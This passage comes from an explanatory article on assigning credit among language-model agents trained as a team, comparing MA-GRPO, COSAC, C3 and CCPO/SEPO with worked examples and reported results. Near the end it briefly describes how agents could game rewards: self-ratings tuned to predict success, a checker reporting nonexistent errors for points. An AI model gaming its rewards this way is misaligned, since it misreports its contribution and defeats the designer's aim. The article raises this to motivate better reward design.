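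A fixed team can reward agents for work they took no part in. In the warehouse, if A, B and C share a utility because they carry the fridge together, B and C are also rewarded whenever A carries a backpack alone. That extra reward is the term b x_2 from the earlier formula, and it adds noise without improving anyone's incentives. Fixed teams therefore suit agents who do nearly all their work together. Assigning credit separately for each task, as in MACA, is better when partners change from task to task.

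If a designer can calculate difference utilities, the strongest remaining reason to divide agents into teams is to let small groups choose their actions together. Three robots choosing together among ten sites have 1,000 combinations to compare, including all those in which they meet. Four such teams have 4,000 in total, while a single team of all 12 robots would have a trillion.

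## Crediting individuals when only the team is scored

Suppose a team of language models writes a short Python program. A planner outlines an approach, a coder writes the program, and a checker corrects it. The designer can run the finished program against a set of tests, but she has no test for the outline. The program's results don't reliably show whether the outline was good, because the coder can make a mistake while following a good outline or ignore a muddled one and still succeed. The team therefore receives a single score, and there are no local rewards to pool.

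A difference utility calculated from the record does not help either, for the same reason as with the cleaners in Cleanup. If the designer deletes the planner's outline from the record, the program still passes the same tests, so the planner's difference utility is zero however much the outline helped.

When only the team is scored, researchers often treat training as a team game. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a formal model in which an agent's observation is the prompt it receives, its action is its whole response, and all the agents share one reward.

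### The same credit for every agent

The standard shared-reward method is MA-GRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation). Like the method of Jha and colleagues, it scores several attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average from each score, often also dividing by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage", which the method applies to everything each agent wrote in that attempt. The update makes this text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

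If four attempts score 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. The planner will become less likely to write the last attempt's outline, even if that outline was the best of the four.

MA-GRPO needs no central critic, which *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) calls resource-intensive and unstable for language models. Like a critic's estimate of the expected score, the group's average does not remove the noise from teammates. *MAS-OPD* (2026) adds that comparisons within a group become less fair as a conversation goes on. By the time the checker acts, each attempt has produced a different program, so the algorithm compares checkers' responses to different prompts.

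An example from *COSAC* shows how a shared advantage can give correct and incorrect agents the same signal. Four copies of a small model answered in turn which of air, ice, sand and water would spread out to fill a larger container. The first and last chose air, which is right, and the two in between chose water. The team scored 0.5, and MA-GRPO gave all four an advantage of −0.016. COSAC, the paper's own method, gave the two correct agents +0.040 and +0.138, and the other two −0.109 each.

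### The aristocrat utility

COSAC builds on a utility that Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 2001. Instead of comparing an agent's action with a fixed one, the aristocrat utility compares it with the agent's own average behaviour:

AU_i(z) = G(z) − E[G(z_-i + a′_i)]

where a′_i is an action that agent i draws afresh from its current probabilities, while everyone else's actions stay the same. Wolpert and Tumer chose the name loosely, because the utility measures how far the agent's action stands above its average one. Like every difference utility, it is fully factored. Under assumptions they call "usually benign", it also has the lowest expected opacity of them all.

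Wolpert and Tumer saw a practical difficulty with the aristocrat utility. An agent needs the probabilities of its own actions to calculate the subtracted term. Those probabilities change once it starts to maximise the new utility, which is then no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's new behaviour. They mostly avoided the problem by using a fixed average action instead. Modern training methods can recalculate the term for every batch of attempts, and a slightly outdated value adds noise without changing which action the agent learns to prefer.

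### When a later agent reads the message

The aristocrat utility keeps the other agents' actions fixed, which suits agents that act at the same time. It suits a language-model team less well when the agents act in sequence. For example, a coding agent reads the outline before it writes anything, so a change to the outline could also change the code.

For example, a planner writes a short or a detailed outline with equal probability. The coder's program works 50 per cent of the time after a short outline and 80 per cent of the time after a detailed one. The team scores 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one, and loses 0.1 for the extra text if the outline is detailed. The average score is therefore 0.5 with a short outline, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 with a detailed one, and 0.6 overall.

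If the program stays fixed when the planner resamples its outline, only the penalty for text changes. The aristocrat utility is then +0.05 for every short outline and −0.05 for every detailed one. A planner that maximised it would learn to write short outlines, and the average score would fall to 0.5.

The aristocrat utility is fully factored in this example, so the result shows a limit of factoredness. Its definition compares two actions of one agent while the other agents' actions stay the same. For any given program, the short outline gives a higher G. But the designer wants to know how G changes when the coder responds to a different outline, which factoredness doesn't cover.

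COSAC handles this by keeping only the earlier agents' actions fixed and letting the later agents respond. If the agents act in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, the credit for agent k's action is

A_k = E[G | a_1, …, a_k] − E[G | a_1, …, a_(k−1)]

which is the change in the expected score when agent k acts. The paper calls the underlying utility the sequential aristocrat utility. In the example, the expected score is 0.6 before anyone acts. A detailed outline raises it to 0.7, so the planner receives +0.10. If the program then works, the score is 0.9, so the coder receives +0.20.

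| Outline and program | Probability | G | Shared advantage | Planner's credit | Coder's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, works | 25% | 1.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Short, broken | 25% | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Detailed, works | 40% | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Detailed, broken | 10% | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

In every row, the two credits add up to the shared advantage. Averaged over what the coder might do, the shared advantage is also −0.1 for a short outline and +0.1 for a detailed one, so with enough attempts the planner would learn the same thing from the shared advantage as from its own credit. But only about 5 per cent of the variance in the shared advantage comes from the planner's choice, so in a single attempt a short outline can look better than a detailed one.

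The team's objective is therefore unchanged. Each agent is still trained to raise G, and its individual credit is a less noisy estimate of how its own text affected G. Giving agents different private utilities, by contrast, could create objectives that conflict with G or with each other.

Neither signal accounts for how much the coder could improve. Suppose that, with practice, the coder could write a working program 90 per cent of the time after either kind of outline. Short outlines would then be worth 0.9 and detailed ones 0.8. But the planner learns to write detailed outlines, so the coder gets less practice with short ones. The team could settle at 0.8, much like the two agents that kept their old message format. Better credit may make this more likely, because the planner abandons short outlines sooner.

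### How COSAC estimates the credit

In practice, the designer doesn't know these expected scores. COSAC estimates them from an ordinary batch of attempts, each scored once. It first fits a regression that predicts the team's score as a sum of one term for each agent:

Ĝ(a) = φ_1(a_1) + φ_2(a_2) + … + φ_K(a_K)

The regression needs a manageable list of actions, but language models can write almost anything, so COSAC grouped their responses. For the science questions, it grouped them by the answer chosen. For programming, a separate small model converted each response into numbers, and COSAC grouped similar responses into four to eight bins for each agent.

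The later agents then write new continuations from the messages of an actual attempt. COSAC samples one set that starts after agent k's message and another in which agent k also redraws its own message. The regression predicts the score of each continuation, so the designer runs no further tests. The credit is the difference between the two average predictions. The earlier agents' terms cancel, which leaves

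Â_k = φ_k(a_k) − E[φ_k(a′_k)] + Σ_{j>k} ( E[φ_j | a_1, …, a_k] − E[φ_j | a_1, …, a_(k−1)] )

The first two terms are the direct part of the credit, and the sum is the downstream part. A detailed outline has a direct credit of −0.05, because it costs 0.05 more than the average outline. Its downstream credit is +0.15, because it raises the coder's chance of success from an average of 65 per cent to 80 per cent. Its total credit is therefore +0.10.

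COSAC updates the agents in the order they act. When it updates the planner, the coder has not changed yet, so the sampled programs still show how the coder behaves. HA-GRPO instead reweights old attempts to account for agents that have already changed, but its noise can grow exponentially with the number of earlier updates.

An ablation in *COSAC* supports including the downstream part of the credit. In simulated games where agents mostly copied the previous agent's action, the full credit did clearly better than the direct part alone. When agents had no general tendency to follow the previous agent, the direct part alone did as well or slightly better.

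The estimate can be no more accurate than the regression behind it. A sum of separate terms can miss what agents achieve together, as the earlier parity game showed, although COSAC can add terms for pairs. Sorting texts into bins also hides differences between texts in the same bin. In the question about the container, the first agent chose air but gave the false explanation that "only a solid expands to fill space". Because COSAC sorted responses by their answer, it gave this agent positive credit for the whole message, including the explanation.

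### Faster learning in small tests

The clearest evidence for COSAC's accuracy comes from simulated games in which the researchers could calculate the exact credit. Each agent in turn chose one of four actions. With 16 agents, COSAC's mean squared error was about one-thirtieth of MA-GRPO's. The reward in this test was a plain sum of the agents' contributions, as the regression assumes. In another test with four agents, COSAC's error rose when the agents' actions interacted more strongly, but it remained the lowest of the methods compared.

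The effect on learning was much smaller. "Regret" measures how far the team's reward fell short during training. MA-GRPO had slightly lower regret than COSAC with two agents (0.116 against 0.125), the two were nearly equal with four, and COSAC's was 18 per cent lower with ten. A large gain in accuracy can bring only a modest gain in learning because MA-GRPO's errors are mostly noise, which averages out over many attempts.

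For language models, *COSAC* defines training regret as 1 minus the average team reward over all of training. On ten science questions, when the team was rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC's regret was 0.279, 17 per cent lower than the 0.337 of MA-GRPO, the best baseline without a critic. When the reward was the share of agents with the correct answer, COSAC's regret was only about 7 per cent lower, and MA-GRPO finished with a slightly higher average reward.

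On Python programming, COSAC's training regret was 61 per cent lower than MA-GRPO's. Most of that reduction came from one of the ten tasks, converting degrees to radians, where COSAC's average reward was 0.964 and MA-GRPO's was 0.305. Without that task, the reduction was 24 per cent. COSAC did better on four of the ten tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The paper calls the test exploratory because runs on the same task are not independent.

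The researchers measured reward on the same questions and programming tasks they used for training, and each science run repeated a single question for 25 rounds. Low training regret therefore means that the team learned those tasks quickly, not that it would do better on new ones. In 22 of the 30 paired programming runs, both methods ended with the same reward.

The comparisons also leave out most of the computation that the continuations require. COSAC scores them without running tests, but the later agents must still generate the text. For the science questions, the researchers allotted three hours of computing time to COSAC and one and a half to MA-GRPO. Short Python tests usually take much less time than generating text, so avoiding them saves little. The saving would be larger if scoring required a human judge or a physical robot.

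### Replaying the rest of the run

A designer who can run and score extra continuations can measure a message's credit without a regression. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose C3, which returns to the point where an agent wrote its message, tries alternative messages, and lets the later agents finish the run each time. The message's credit is the average score of the runs that follow it minus the average for the alternatives. For example, if a detailed outline averaged 0.7 over enough continuations and a short one averaged 0.5, the detailed outline would receive 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2.

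A physical robot team can't easily return to an earlier moment, but a language-model team can if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next in this record. If the record leaves out something that matters, such as an agent's change to an outside database, the replay may not show what would have happened.

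The experiments compared C3 with MA-GRPO and the critic-based MAPPO. A small model played both a Reasoner, which wrote a plan, and an Actor, which solved a mathematical problem. Each method used eight scored runs per problem, which C3 arranged as two plans with four solutions each. The results are percentages of test problems solved, averaged over five training runs, whereas the COSAC figures measure regret.

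| Test | MAPPO | MA-GRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| CMATH | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

C3's lead is large on MATH500 and close to zero on the two easiest tests. Its lead on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, is less than one problem. These models could write at most 512 tokens per response. A second experiment used a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method. C3 improved the starting model by an average of 2.26 points on four tests, and MAPPO improved it by 1.17. MA-GRPO's training became unstable late in that experiment.

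Longer chains of agents are harder for C3. Chen and colleagues divided the continuations for the first agent's messages into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message had very little effect on the final score in the longest chain, though the noise also roughly doubled from two agents to ten. Based on their reported figures, each alternative would need roughly 65 continuations for two independent estimates to correlate at 0.5.

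A fixed budget makes this worse, because C3 cannot give each of five agents two alternatives to compare if it has only eight runs. *COSAC* reports poor results for C3 for a similar reason. In its tests, C3 ran separate replays for every agent, which used up the scored runs and left fewer updates or smaller batches. Chen and colleagues let the same eight runs serve both agents. The two papers therefore reach different results partly because they arranged and counted the replays differently. Neither tested C3's training on language-model teams with more than four agents.

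### Removing an agent

CCPO uses a simpler comparison, between the team's score and what it would have been without the agent. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Thinker, which writes out its reasoning, and a Solver, which gives the final answer. For each attempt, the Solver also answers the problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score alone. This is close to a difference utility with "absent" as the fixed action, except that the Solver's answer can change when the Thinker is absent.

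Suppose the coder in the earlier example averages 0.4 without any outline. A short outline earns an average credit of +0.1 and a detailed one +0.3. These credits still differ by 0.2, but both are 0.2 higher than with the sequential aristocrat utility. Chen and colleagues prove that calculating an agent's credit by removing it shifts all its credits at a given point by the same amount, and more attempts do not reduce the shift. The shift does not change the ranking of that agent's messages, but it can mislead a designer who compares credit between agents.

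It is less clear that CCPO gives the Thinker a better learning signal. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo score leaves the expected update unchanged and can reduce noise, but they compare this with a shared reward from which nothing has been subtracted. Training methods such as MA-GRPO already subtract the group's average. After that step, the solo score only adds noise, because the Solver's solo answer is sampled separately and does not depend on what the Thinker wrote in that attempt. Averaging many solo answers would remove the noise, but the result would be the same for every attempt, so subtracting the group's average would cancel it out.

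The results are mixed, as this argument would suggest. With GRPO, the single-agent method on which MA-GRPO is based, all four base models scored higher on MATH500 with CCPO than with the shared reward, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, switching from the shared reward to CCPO raised one model's score from 20 to 35 per cent and lowered another's from 57.5 to 45 per cent. With a different optimiser, one model scored 84.4 per cent on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0 per cent with the shared reward. Li and colleagues ran each setting once, and CCPO needed additional scored answers, so small differences may be due to chance or the extra computing. The gains could also come from how CCPO rescales rewards or from the different signal it gives the Solver.

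### Mixing team rewards with rewards for a role

The Solver's signal in CCPO is a mixture. The team would have no answer without the Solver, so Li and colleagues instead combine the team's score with the Solver's score when it works alone:

r_Solver = g × (team score) + (1 − g) × (solo score)

after putting both scores on a common scale. The weight g rises when the Thinker has been helpful in the past and falls when it hasn't. This goes beyond individual credit for G, because the designer is now also rewarding the Solver for being good at something the team does not need. It may be a useful safeguard against a poor Thinker, but a Solver could raise its reward by practising on its own instead of learning to use the Thinker's messages.

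The same paper's second method, SEPO, gives the team's result much more weight. The team scores +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each agent then rates its own contribution and its partner's, and the algorithm turns the ratings into a small bonus or penalty. With the default settings, an agent receives between 0.8 and 1.2 after a correct answer and between −1.2 and −0.8 after a wrong one, so a correct answer always gives it a higher score than a wrong one, whatever the ratings.

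The adjustment may still reward an agent for predicting the team's result rather than for contributing to it. An agent gains from a high share of the credit when the answer is correct and from a low share when it is wrong, so it can earn more by guessing whether the team will succeed and rating itself high or low to match. Li and colleagues warn that such ratings can be noisy or exploitable. With a fixed optimiser, SEPO matched the shared reward on MATH500 for one model and beat it by 1.4 points for another.

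Other systems let the designer choose the mixture. Agent Lightning, a training framework from Microsoft Research, supports rewards for individual agents and tool calls, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). It leaves the exact division of credit to each application. *MAS-OPD* used MA-GRPO as a baseline, removing the role-specific rewards and keeping only the team reward to stay true to the original method.

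A role reward gives an agent frequent, clear feedback, but it has the same weakness as a local reward. A checker that earns a point for every error it reports can gain by reporting errors that don't exist, and the coder may then break a working program. Individual credit from C3 would discourage this, because a false report that breaks the program lowers the score of the replayed run. A designer who can replay runs therefore needs role rewards less, unless the team succeeds so rarely that almost every replay scores zero.
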